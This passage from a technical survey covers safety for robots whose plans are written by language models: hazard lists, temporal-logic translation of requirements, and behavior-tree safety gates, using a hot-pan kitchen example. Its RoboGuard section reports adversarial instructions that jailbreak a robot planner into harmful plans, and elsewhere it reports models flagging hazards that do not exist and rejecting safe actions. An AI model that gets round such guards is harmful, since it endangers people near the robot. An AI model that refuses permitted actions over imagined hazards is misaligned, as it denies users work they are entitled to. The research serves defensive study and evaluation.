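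The complete system did much worse when it started untrained and learned from its own corrections. In five successive groups of ten scenes, human reviewers judged the final plan both safe and complete for 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 of the ten scenes.

The selected rules changed the plans on a physical robot. When told to put a roll of tape on a shelf, the robot first moved a pair of scissors out of the way. But the output is a fixed sequence of actions, and the rules are English sentences that no verifier can check. Wu and colleagues state that their method does not replace formal verification, and they leave constraints about time to future work.

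### Risks that depend on the next action and risks that persist

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A situational risk is a state that becomes dangerous because of what the robot is about to do, such as a dusty plate it is about to put food on. A temporal risk is a persistent unsafe state that the robot must resolve before the task ends, such as a running tap. The robot may have caused it, or it may have been there from the start, like a rag on the floor that someone could slip on.

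The system works alongside a planner that chooses one action at a time. At each step, the system takes the camera image, the last action and the planned next action. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, updates a graph of the objects, their states and their relative positions. The graph keeps objects that have gone out of view, so a running tap stays in the graph when the robot turns away.

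A program then compares the graph with a set of rules. Each rule specifies a dangerous state, the intended action if the risk is situational, and the condition that shows the risk has gone. For example, one rule applies when something flammable is next to a heat source, and the robot satisfies it by separating the two before the task ends. The system changes the planner's prompt only if a rule matches, adding instructions on how and when to deal with the risk.

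The researchers tested this on IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household tasks with 388 hidden risks. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

| Safety information given to the planner | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.3% | 18.4% |
| general safety advice at every step | 57.6% | 30.2% |
| rules chosen by similarity to the whole scene | 62.0% | 24.0% |
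| the full system | 71.3% | 48.7% |

General advice made the robot safer but reduced its task completion rate by almost 12 percentage points. Rules chosen by similarity reduced the rate by seven points and improved safety less. Only the full system improved both safety and task completion.

The timing of safety steps also matters. The system's first version had the planner resolve persistent risks immediately, so the robot would turn off a tap before the cup was full. Task completion on 90 test tasks fell from 63.3% to 60.0%, then rose to 64.4% after the system learned from 60 other tasks.

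A generator that writes the whole tree in advance can use the same distinction. A situational risk needs a condition that protects a particular action, while a persistent risk needs an action that must succeed before the whole tree can succeed.

### Estimating how likely a failure is

The rules above treat a hazard as either present or absent. Dash, Kaura and colleagues (2026) instead estimate probabilities in *Anticipate, Adapt, Act*, for a robot that shares household tasks with a person who may drop things. A language model predicts the next four tasks from the current task, examples of what the person has done before and a description of the scene. The planner then takes the current task and the first predicted one as a joint goal.

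Dash and colleagues estimated the chance of failure from simulations, not with the language model. They simulated each of 11 tasks ten times with random errors in the person's actions. From these runs they calculated P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the person's action a in state s leads to state s′. In one example, the simulated person had a 0.6 probability of putting the bread in the toaster after picking it up.

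A probabilistic planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. It gains reward if the robot picks up a fragile object that a person nearby might otherwise handle, or brings a mop to where something might spill. It loses reward if the person picks up a fragile object with no mop nearby. Every robot action also carries a penalty, so the planner weighs prevention against effort.

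On five simulated pairs of tasks, such as preparing toast and coffee, this method completed 84.8% of tasks. The planner without the predictions and the added rewards completed 57.1%, and a language model alone completed 20%. The improvement in preventing failures was smaller. The person's actions failed in an average of 10.6 out of 30 runs, compared with 12.2 for the planner alone, and for toast and coffee they failed more often with the full method (12 against 9). Much of the method's advantage came after failures, when the robot recovered from an average of 8.2 of the 10.6.

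Ten simulations will miss a failure with a 5% probability more often than not. The planner can also choose an action despite a hazard it has identified. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 2 points for waiting, and driving has a 1% chance of causing a collision. The expected penalty for driving is then 1 point, so the planner drives. A large enough collision penalty would change that decision, but Dash and colleagues found that giving more weight to failures reduced them only up to a point, after which they increased again. Designers can use estimates like these to decide which hazards to address first, but not to prove that the robot never drives while a person is near.

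### The kitchen hazards

A planner that receives "take the pan to the table" and a photograph of the kitchen should find at least four hazards.

| Hazard | Visible when the planner writes the tree | Arises only during execution | What the tree needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan | the pan is on a lit hob | the robot carries the heat towards people | a limit on speed and braking while the gripper holds the pan |
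| Person approaching | where people are standing now | someone comes within 0.5 m | a check that repeats while the robot drives |
| Hob left on | the hob is lit | the robot removes the pan and leaves the hob burning | an action that switches off the hob |
| Wet floor | a puddle that is already there | the pan spills on the way | a check of the route that repeats while the robot drives |

A photograph of an empty kitchen contains no evidence of the second hazard, so a planner that lists only visible hazards will leave out PersonClear. To include it, the planner has to use the general knowledge that people move around in kitchens.

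The lit hob is visible from the start, but switching it off isn't part of the instruction, and none of the three skills in the kitchen tree can do it. If the robot has no other skill that can, the planner should tell the user. If it does, the tree should switch off the hob before PickPan, provided the food is cooked, because a one-armed robot can't turn a knob while its gripper holds the pan.

The hazards also affect each other. Braking hard for a person can spill the pan and make the floor wet, so a planner that handles each row separately can make one hazard worse by mitigating another.

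### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A model may correctly name a hazard when asked but ignore it when planning. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng et al., 2026) tested this by giving 11 models the same kitchen scenes in two settings. The scenes used 30 simulated kitchens and six types of hazard: appliance misuse, falls, fire, property damage, spoiled food and unsanitary conditions. In one setting, the model judged whether a scene contained a hazard and described any it found. In the other, it had to choose the next action during a household task, and the correct choice was the action that removed the hazard.

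The table gives average scores when the model received an accurate written description of the scene as well as the image.

| Model | Hazards recognised | Hazards acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples only) | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

With the image alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 52.5% of hazards and acted on 33.1%, so perception is a large part of the problem. But the gap between recognising and acting remains even with a written description of the room. Given one, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B recognised every fire hazard (typically a stove left on) but acted on only 44.2% of them. A general inability to plan doesn't explain this gap, because Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard, and most of the models' wrong actions were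 steps towards the task's goal.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had one copy of the model look for hazards and pass them to a second copy, which did the planning. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the share of hazards the model acted on rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. The effect varied by hazard type, with the share rising from 0.7% to 71.1% for appliance misuse but falling from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire hazards.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because a model got credit only if it removed the hazard immediately. A plan to switch off the stove a few steps later counted as a failure, although waiting can be correct for the persistent risks that Sima and colleagues describe. But the test was easy in one respect, because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave the model a correct history of earlier actions at every step, so its own mistakes could not accumulate.

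*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks with many hazards in each. It defined 41 causes of hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner, and tested nine models on text descriptions of households. In the first part, the models classified 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe. In the second part, they wrote complete plans for 243 tasks, with an average of 22 steps and 12 potential hazards. A simulator checked for hazards before each action, and at the end it checked for things like an open fridge or a stove left on. The last two columns of the table give the share of tasks each model completed without any hazard, first with no safety guidance and then with the guidance that worked best for that model.

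| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions accepted | Safe plans, no guidance | Safe plans, best guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Failure to act on knowledge explains only part of the difference between judging actions and writing plans. A plan has to avoid every hazard, so small error rates compound. If Qwen3-32B judged 12 hazards independently and got each right 91.8% of the time, it would get all 12 right in only 36% of tasks. Its plans were free of hazards in 28% of tasks without guidance and 51% at best. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 91%, but its plans were hazard-free in 37% of tasks without guidance and 85% at best. Gemini's 37% therefore has more to do with the prompt than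 with compounding errors. The test on single actions included a safety reminder, while the basic planning prompt gave no safety guidance.

One form of guidance was a written summary of the hazards in the dataset, which is close to giving the planner a finished hazard list. It raised Gemini's share of safe, completed plans from 35.8% to 67.5%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 15.6% to 16.9%. In a similar result from Sima and colleagues, a planner given only the rules that applied, without instructions on how to follow them, completed 28.1% of tasks safely, compared with 48.7% for the full system. A correct list in the prompt is therefore not enough, especially for the smaller models that can run on a robot's own computer, whereas a condition in the tree does not depend on the model applying the list.

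The timing of hazards also differed between models. Among the plans that were unsafe after a model had reviewed its own work, 67% had hazards only during the task, 19% only afterwards and 14% both. Gemini was unusual in that 62% of its unsafe tasks were due to hazards left at the end. In the kitchen, such a hazard would be a hob left burning after the pan had been delivered safely.

### Needless rules and missing hazards

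Models also report hazards that aren't there. Nearly all the models in SafetyALFRED flagged a hazard in more than half of scenes where the researchers had not placed one. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 23% of safe actions. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its plans for hazards, the share of hazard-free plans rose from 61% to 70%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 80% to 61%. Fewer tasks were completed safely than before the review.

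A needless rule does more damage in a tree than in a prompt, because a model can disregard a sentence but the robot can't skip a condition that guards an action. Suppose the planner adds the rule "never bring a hot object within 1 m of a person". If the family is sitting at the table, the robot can't bring the hot pan to them. An engineer can catch this by checking a liveness property, namely that the task is still possible under all the rules together.

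No comparable check exists for a hazard that is missing from the list. A program can search every combination of known risk factors up to a chosen size. Fifty factors, for example, form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. But people choose which factors to include and how many to combine. Chen and colleagues stopped at three to keep the computation manageable. Such a search will miss any accident that requires a fourth factor or a factor that nobody listed.

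Measuring performance against a reference list has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues report that their inspectors reconstructed about 98% of the applicable rules missing from their input, but this figure covers only rules already identified for those scenes. A hazard that the annotators overlooked doesn't affect the score. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their 41 causes may omit rare hazards. Wu and colleagues' system can add new rules as it works, but another language model approves them, so an addition shows only that the earlier list was incomplete.

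The kitchen constraint has a gap of this kind because it mentions only people. ARGOS's rule base also has an entry for pets, listed as 10 to 80 cm tall and able to accelerate suddenly at more than 3 m/s². The proof that the robot never moves while a person is near would still be correct if the robot drove into the dog while carrying a pan of hot oil.

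## Translating safety requirements into logical formulas

A hazard list is written in English, but a verifier can only check formulas. To translate "don't drive while anyone is close", an engineer or a language model has to decide several things that the sentence doesn't specify.

The engineer first identifies the entities in the requirement. The restriction on driving applies only to the mobile base, so the robot may still lower the pan with someone beside it. "Anyone" means every person the robot can detect, and the engineer may decide to include the dog.

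The next step is to define the predicates, which are statements about sensor data that are true or false at each moment. Let d be the distance in metres from the closest person to the nearest part of the robot or pan, and let v be the speed of the base in metres per second. Then *near* can mean d ≤ 0.5, and *moving* can mean v > 0.01, because a wheel sensor rarely reads exactly zero. We measure d from the nearest part of the robot or pan because a sensor at the robot's centre can read 0.5 m when a pan that sticks out 0.4 m from there is only 10 cm from someone.

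The wording then suggests a temporal pattern. "Never" and "while" usually call for "always", "before" for "until", and "within half a second" for an "eventually" with a time limit. Finally, somebody has to choose the numbers. The user said only "close", and the engineer turned that into 0.5 m.

### Three kitchen requirements

The rule "never drive with a person near" is an invariant:

G ¬(near ∧ moving)

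The requirement could plausibly be mistranslated as G (start → ¬near), where *start* is true at the tick when DriveToTable begins, because "don't drive" can also mean "don't set off". In the earlier run, a person leans in at tick 41, just after the robot has set off. The run satisfies this formula because nobody was near when the robot started, but it violates the invariant.

"Turn off the hob before leaving" is an ordering rule. Let *off* mean that the hob is off and *away* that the base is more than 1 m from it. The formula is

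(¬away U off) ∨ G ¬away

where the part after ∨ allows for a robot that never leaves. A translator might instead write G (¬off → F off), meaning that a lit hob must eventually go off. If the robot carries the pan to the table, returns ten minutes later and then turns off the hob, it satisfies that formula but breaks the ordering rule.

The ordering formula stops applying after the hob has been off once. If someone relights the hob and the robot makes another delivery, the robot may leave the flame burning. To cover every departure, the engineer can write G ((¬away ∧ X away) → off), which requires the hob to be off at the last tick before the robot moves away.

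"Stop within 0.5 s if a person comes near" needs signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements are inequalities over real-valued signals, and its operators can carry time limits in seconds. LTL can only count ticks, so a limit of five ticks would mean something different if an engineer changed the tick rate. In STL the requirement is

G (d ≤ 0.5 → F[0, 0.5] v ≤ 0.01)

At every moment when a person is near, the base must come to rest at some point in the next half second. It is easy to attach the time limit to G (always) instead of F (eventually) by mistake, as in G[0, 0.5] (d ≤ 0.5 → F v ≤ 0.01). This formula only applies to people who are near in the first half second of the run. If a person comes near ten seconds into the run and the robot takes three seconds to stop, the run satisfies the formula but violates the requirement.

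Even the formula with the limit in the right place permits something its author probably didn't intend. A robot that creeps towards a person and pauses for an instant every 0.4 s satisfies it. A stricter version is

G (G[0, 0.5] d ≤ 0.5 → F[0.5, 0.5] v ≤ 0.01)

which requires the base to be at rest whenever a person has been near for a full half second.

The robot must also be physically able to meet the time limit. To stop from 0.3 m/s in 0.5 s, it must brake at 0.6 m/s², six times the 0.1 m/s² assumed earlier for a full pan. At the gentler rate, it could meet the limit only if it drove at 0.05 m/s or less. The timed rule is also weaker than the invariant, since a base that never moves near a person automatically satisfies it. The timed rule is useful for cases the invariant can't handle, such as when a person steps in front of the robot faster than it can brake.

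STL can also measure how well a run satisfies a formula, a quantity called robustness. "Or" takes the larger of two values and "always" takes the smallest value over time, so the robustness of the invariant is

ρ = min over t of max(d(t) − 0.5, 0.01 − v(t))

If the robot drives at 0.3 m/s throughout and comes no closer than 0.55 m to anyone, ρ is 0.05. The run satisfies the invariant, but with a distance sensor that can be wrong by 10 cm, the engineer can't be sure that it did. (The formula compares metres with metres per second, so in practice engineers rescale the signals first.)

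### How well language models translate

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models understand safety requirements well enough to write them as LTL formulas. Four experts wrote templates, such as "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be turned off". A program filled in the objects from each simulated home, and annotators wrote an English sentence for each formula. The models were given the sentences and a list of permitted propositions, and had to reproduce the formulas. They didn't have to choose sensors or thresholds, so the test covers only part of the work described above.

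A correct formula need not be identical to the experts' formula. For example, G (near → ¬moving) is equivalent to the kitchen invariant. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no run satisfies one and violates the other. To check this, a program converts φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ into Büchi automata, which are finite state machines that accept or reject infinite runs. It then searches for a run that either automaton accepts. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

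The table gives the share of equivalent formulas, followed by results from two further tests of the same models.

| Model | Equivalent formulas | Plans that were successful and safe | Simulated runs that were successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
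| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 34.1% | not tested |

The large models made almost no syntax errors, so a verifier would accept nearly all of their wrong formulas. Two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size a robot might run on board, got at most 1.2% of their formulas right.

Invariants were harder to translate than ordering rules. GPT-5 translated 99.3% of ordering rules correctly but only 36.7% of invariants, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated 96.8% and 74.4%. Zhan and colleagues trace the difference to conditional prohibitions such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", where the model has to identify the condition and link it to the right objects. The kitchen invariant is one such prohibition. The scores don't distinguish formulas that forbid too much from those that permit too much, although only the latter are dangerous.

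In the plan test, the models wrote high-level plans for 91 long household tasks, with the experts' formulas in the prompt, and a program checked each plan against those formulas. Writing the rules as logic helped the models only slightly more than writing them in English, so the main benefit of a formula is that a program can check the plan against it. Claude Sonnet 4's plans were both successful and safe 76.4% of the time with no safety rules, 83.7% with English rules and 84.6% with formulas.

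In the trajectory test, a simulator with more detailed physics ran the models' actions in 211 scenes, five times per scene. A program merged each scene's five runs into a tree and checked it with computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that can state that something holds on every branch. Scores were much lower than in the plan test, but the tasks and simulator also differed, so the drop doesn't measure execution errors alone. With formulas in the prompt, the share of successful, safe runs rose from 22.9% to 30.8% for GPT-5, but it fell for the other three language models compared this way.

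Many violations happened between the steps of a plan. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle without bringing it within 0.5 m of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 runs was both successful and safe, because the route-planning software did not account for the rule and led the robot past towels. The same problem can go unnoticed in the kitchen if a plan lists "go to the table" as one step.

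Zhan and colleagues also compared their checker with a language model acting as judge. The judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe runs, either by classifying them as safe or by attributing the violation to the wrong part. The checker gives no guarantee either, since it checks only the five sampled runs and can miss a violation that would appear in another.

### Writing formulas for the current scene

Templates work when the designer knows which objects a home contains. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system for robots that discover their surroundings as they go. Before deployment, a designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a description of the robot's commands. As it operates, the robot builds a map of regions and objects. For each rule, a language model briefly explains why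 it matters in the current scene, then writes an LTL formula about the robot's commands. With a person on the map, the harm rule becomes G ¬goto(person_1). RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" to form the safety specification.

The model that writes the safety formulas is separate from the planner and never sees the user's instruction. This protects against adversarial instructions, which are worded to get a model to ignore its safety training. If the planner wrote the formulas, an instruction that corrupted the plan could corrupt them too. Ravichandran and colleagues call the separate model the "root of trust".

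RoboGuard then checks the plan against the specification by converting the specification into an automaton and feeding it the plan one step at a time. If someone is sitting at the kitchen table, for example, the specification might be G ¬goto(table), which forbids the robot from ever going there. The automaton stays in its safe state when the plan has the robot pick up the pan, but goto(table) moves it into a state from which it can't return. RoboGuard then rejects the plan and returns the specification in its place. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or drops it. The robot can satisfy the returned specification by standing still, because nothing in it requires the robot to find another place for the pan.

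RoboGuard was tested with 70 harmful instructions in three kinds of simulated environment. When asked directly, the unguarded planner almost always refused, but the strongest adversarial method got it to produce harmful plans in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. The rate was 5.2% when the attacker could see and adapt to the internal state of the guard and the map. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all the harmful plans. All ten safe tasks still succeeded in both settings, but ten tasks that mostly involve finding and inspecting objects are a weak test of whether the guard is too strict.

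The short reasons mattered. In a separate comparison, harmful plans got through in 4.3% of trials with the reasons and 12.8% without them. In a published example, the model without reasons forgot to protect the person and banned the robot from a doorway altogether. With reasons, it protected the person and noted that the robot must leave the doorway "immediately", but the formula it wrote was

G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))

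If a formula uses F ("eventually") to require that a robot leave a doorway, a robot that blocks the doorway for an hour before leaving still satisfies it. To require the robot to leave immediately, the formula needs X ("at the next time step") instead of F.

RoboGuard guarantees only that an accepted plan satisfies the formula the model wrote, and the formula depends on an accurate map and suitable propositions. For example, G ¬goto(person_1) forbids driving to a person but not driving past one, so a robot could pass within 0.3 m of someone on its way to the table. Expressing the kitchen rule would require a proposition about distance. A later guardrail, *RoboSafe* (2025), checks before each action whether conditions about the order of events are met, but it uses a vision-language model to decide, whereas RoboGuard uses an automaton.

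### Formulas derived from safety standards

The rules can also come from published standards. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, start from ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems. A language model, prompted to act as a senior functional safety expert, interprets the standard and returns four items: the maximum relative speed v_max of person and robot, the signal delay T_stop, the braking distance d_brake, and how thoroughly the system must detect its own dangerous faults. A program puts the first three into a fixed predicate:

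d(t) ≥ v_max · T_stop + 1.5 · d_brake

The program stops if the fault-detection requirement doesn't fit the standard's Category 3, a class of fault-tolerant design. Engineers have to verify the result, and the language model isn't used once the robot is running.

The kitchen robot shows why that verification matters. Suppose a person walks towards it at 1 m/s while it drives at 0.3 m/s, so v_max is 1.3 m/s. The longest delay Huang and colleagues measured was about 0.058 s, and the braking distance with a full pan is 0.45 m, so the predicate requires a distance of 1.3 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.75 m. But the robot takes three seconds to stop, and the person could walk 3 m in that time. T_stop includes the time for sensing and computing but not for braking, so only the factor of 1.5 allows for the person's movement while the robot slows down. This makes the predicate far too permissive for a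 robot that must brake gently. The problem is much smaller for an industrial arm that stops in a tenth of a second, because the person would cover just 10 cm in that time.

Huang and colleagues tested the system's speed and its response to hardware faults. They didn't test whether the language model interpreted the standard correctly, and they don't claim certification.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the translation to the model. Its system, SafeGate, has a library of hazard templates that people wrote with reference to the personal care standard ISO 13482. A language model looks for hazards in the user's command, matches each one to a template and fills in the objects. The templates contain invariants, guards that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions that halt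 the robot. The kitchen invariant and the hob rule would fit the first two types, and a person coming too close could be an abort condition.

Fixing the temporal pattern prevents the model from confusing "eventually" with "immediately", though it can still choose the wrong template or object. If SafeGate finds a hazard that no template covers, it withholds permission and asks the user to add a template. This is safer than guessing, but it leaves the hardest part to a user who may know nothing about formal logic. Obi and colleagues report that, across 230 test commands, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer defective commands than the systems they compared it with, while still accepting most harmless ones.

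### Checking the translation

Zhan and colleagues could score translations because experts had already written correct ones. A new requirement has no expert translation to compare against, so engineers need other ways to find mistakes.

Developers can ask a model to translate several paraphrases of a requirement and check whether the formulas are equivalent. The planner SELP similarly groups equivalent translations and chooses one from the largest group. If each translation had a 71.4% chance of being right, as for GPT-5.5, and the errors were independent, at least two out of three would be right 80% of the time. But the errors often share a cause. If every paraphrase contains the word "drive", the model may read it as "set off" each time and make the same mistake in all three formulas.

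Disagreement between two formulas is more informative, because the equivalence check then produces a run that satisfies one and violates the other. The engineer can describe that run to the user: "The robot sets off while you are 0.55 m away. You step closer and it keeps driving. Is that allowed?" The user can answer without reading any logic. The engineer can also keep these runs as tests for later versions of the formula, along with ordinary deliveries that the formula must permit.

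Example runs also expose formulas that hold only because their condition never becomes true. If *near* refers to objects labelled "human" but the robot's detector labels people "person", *near* is always false and every run satisfies the invariant. A test run with a person 0.3 m from the moving robot would reveal the error.

Human review remains necessary, but experts make mistakes too. To illustrate an ordering rule, Zhan and colleagues require a robot that has picked up a knife to cut with it next and then put it down. They translate this as

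G (KnifeHeld → X Cut) ∧ G (Cut → X KnifeDown)

The formula forbids picking up a knife at all, because the translation used a continuing state, holding the knife, where the requirement describes an event, picking it up. Suppose the robot holds the knife at step 1. It must then cut at step 2, which requires holding the knife. Because it holds the knife at step 2, it must cut again at step 3, but it must also have put the knife down by then because it cut at step 2. No plan can do both, since the robot cannot cut without holding the knife.

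People tend to notice an overly strict formula like this, because the verifier rejects good trees and someone investigates. They tend to miss an overly permissive one, because a successful proof gives them no reason to look again and, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes, the coverage of hand-written specifications is difficult to assess. For example, the kitchen sequence with memory checks PersonClear only before it starts DriveToTable. It satisfies the mistranslation G (start → ¬near) on every run, so a model checker would find no counterexample, even though the robot would keep driving when someone stepped close.

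## Placing safety gates in the tree as it is generated

A formula has no effect on the robot until something in the tree enforces it. This is usually a safety gate, a condition that must hold before an action starts and, if the gate is reactive, for as long as the action runs. The language model can build gates as it writes the tree, or an ordinary program can add them to the finished tree.

The builder first chooses the actions that need a safety gate. In the kitchen, these are all the skills that move the base, including DriveToTable and any skill for returning to the hob or docking at a charger. PickPan and PlacePan move only the arm, so they do not need this gate.

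The builder then attaches every constraint that applies to the action, joined by "and", so that one false constraint closes the gate. A condition node can test only the present moment, so a rule about the order of events has to be reworded. "Turn off the hob before leaving" becomes a condition, HobOff, that must succeed before the robot sets off. HobOff goes in the outer sequence, which has memory, and PersonClear goes in the reactive gate. If HobOff were in the reactive gate too, and someone relit the hob while the robot was halfway to the table, the robot would stop there with the pan, although the rule concerns only departure.

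Finally, the builder supplies something safe for the robot to do while the gate is closed:

ReactiveFallback(ReactiveSequence(PersonClear, DriveToTable), Stop)

When someone comes close, the inner sequence fails and the fallback moves on to Stop, which brakes the base. The fallback, like the sequence, has to be reactive, because a fallback with memory would stay at Stop after the person had left.

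Stop also has to return running while the gate is closed. If it returned success, the fallback would succeed too, and the outer sequence would go on to PlacePan and let go of the pan in the middle of the kitchen. If it returned failure, someone walking past would make the whole delivery fail.

This pattern has a flaw that is easy to miss. In their book, Colledanchise and Ögren prove that Fallback(Sequence(P, A), B) is equivalent to "if P then A, else B" when the actions always return running. DriveToTable doesn't. If a chair blocks the route, it fails with nobody near, and the fallback moves on to Stop. The parent node then receives "running", so a branch higher up that could plan another route never gets a tick. A different arrangement gives the same protection and passes the failure upwards:

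ReactiveSequence(ReactiveFallback(PersonClear, Stop), DriveToTable)

(Stop and DriveToTable can both return running under this reactive sequence. BehaviorTree.CPP's documentation advises against that, so an engineer using the library should test the switch between them.)

### Stopping with a hot pan

Stopping satisfies the kitchen constraint, which forbids only movement near people, but it leaves the hot pan next to someone who may turn round and walk into it, or within reach of a toddler. A robot that stops in a doorway also blocks the way out.

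A better alternative would have the robot brake gently enough not to spill, then use its arm, which the constraint does not restrict, to draw the pan in over its base or set it on a heatproof surface within reach. The constraint forbids reversing away from the person, though that may seem safer, because it moves the base while someone is near. An engineer who wants the robot to retreat has to change the formula, for example to forbid only movement towards people. Either way, the hazard analysis has to cover both the alternative and the action it replaces.

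Some machines can't stop at all. A drone that stops flying falls, so its gate needs an alternative that actively returns it to safety.

### A guard that keeps any task safe

Colledanchise and Ögren's *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems* introduces a more general result with the example of a drone. The drone's tree is Sequence(GuaranteeAltitude, PerformMission). The first subtree, the guard, climbs whenever the drone is too low and succeeds when it is high enough. The second, the task, runs only while the guard succeeds. Engineers can then rewrite the mission without risking new bugs in the guard.

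The result treats the robot and its surroundings as a state x, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and battery level. One tick of a subtree changes x to f(x). Each subtree has a success region S, the set of states in which it returns success. The obstacle region O contains the states to avoid, and the initial region I contains the permitted starting states. The guard is *safeguarding* with margin d if it meets three conditions:

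- From every start in I, the guard on its own never lets the state enter O.
- From every start in I, the guard reaches S within a finite time.
- I surrounds S with a margin of d, so every state within distance d of S lies in I. In symbols, {x : inf ‖x − s‖ ≤ d over s in S} ⊂ I.

Suppose the guard is safeguarding and the task is any tree that changes the state by less than d in each tick (max ‖x − f(x)‖ < d). Then Sequence(guard, task) never enters O if it starts anywhere in I.

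While the guard runs, the state stays out of O. Once the state reaches S, the task runs until the state leaves S. One tick of the task moves the state by less than d, so the first state outside S is still in I. The guard then takes over again, and it keeps the state out of O from any state in I. The proof requires a sequence without memory, because the sequence must tick the guard first every time.

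The proof does not use the finite-time condition. That condition ensures that the task can run, since a guard that never succeeded would leave the robot safe but idle. The published definitions also contradict each other, because they place I inside the region where the guard returns running but require I to contain S, which does not overlap that region. The proof still works if I has to contain only the states just outside S, provided that S contains no obstacle states.

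Colledanchise and Ögren work through a battery example in their book. The robot is never more than 100 units from its charger. Each step back covers one unit and uses 0.1% of the battery, so the return takes at most 10%. The guard sends the robot to charge when the battery falls to 20%. If no single step of the task can use 5% or more, the guard always takes over with more than 15% left, and the robot reaches the charger with more than 5%. They then put the same guard in front of a much larger tree, in which a humanoid robot plays ball and takes spoken commands, and the argument still holds. The argument would fail if the robot could go further from the charger, so their version of the definition covers only reachable states.

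### How far away the gate must trigger

The kitchen gate needs a margin too. Suppose the tree ticks 10 times a second, a person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot drives towards them at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The person may cross the threshold just after a check, so the gap can shrink for a whole tick before the next one, by (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.21 m. The robot then needs 0.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.125 m to stop. Braking takes 0.5 s, during which the person walks another 0.8 m. For the base to be at rest by the time the person is 0.5 m away, the gate must trigger at

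0.5 + 0.21 + 0.125 + 0.8 = 1.635 m.

In the kitchen example, the guard succeeds when the gap is at least 1.635 m. One tick of driving reduces that to 1.425 m at worst, which is just enough for the robot to stop in time.

The constraint and the gate therefore need different distances, but a generator can easily use the same one for both. The XML tree shown earlier uses the constraint's 0.5 m as the gate's `min_distance`. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could then reach the pan about a quarter of a second after crossing that threshold, while the robot was still moving at 0.36 m/s.

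The trigger distance depends heavily on speed and braking.

| Robot speed | Braking | Gap lost in one tick | Robot's braking distance | Person's walk during braking | Gate triggers at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.21 m | 0.125 m | 0.80 m | 1.635 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.19 m | 0.045 m | 0.48 m | 1.215 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.17 m | 0.005 m | 0.16 m | 0.835 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m/s² | 0.19 m | 0.45 m | 4.80 m | 5.94 m |

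The last row uses the gentle braking that a full pan requires. Few kitchens have 6 m of clear space, so a robot limited to such gentle braking would rarely leave the hob. Covering the pan with a lid would allow harder braking and help more than any change to the tree.

None of these figures includes sensor delay. At 0.5 m/s, each tenth of a second between the camera image and the result of PersonClear adds 0.21 m to the trigger distance. Moon and Cohen, in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, point out that large vision-language models can check a condition written in plain English against an image, but need too much computation for many applications. If such a model took half a second to decide whether anyone was near, the gate would have to trigger at 2.685 m.

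When a person stands right at the threshold, small errors in the measured distance can open and close the gate at almost every tick, which Colledanchise and Ögren call chattering. In the kitchen, each switch would jolt the pan. The battery guard avoids chattering because a robot at the charger stays until the battery is full. PersonClear could similarly require 1.635 m while the base is moving but 2 m before it sets off again.

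### When a language model writes the task

The safety result allows any task subtree, including one written by a language model. An engineer could prove once that the guard works and then put it in front of every generated tree, even those with missing checks or steps in the wrong order. But the guarantee depends on conditions that a generated tree can violate in several ways.

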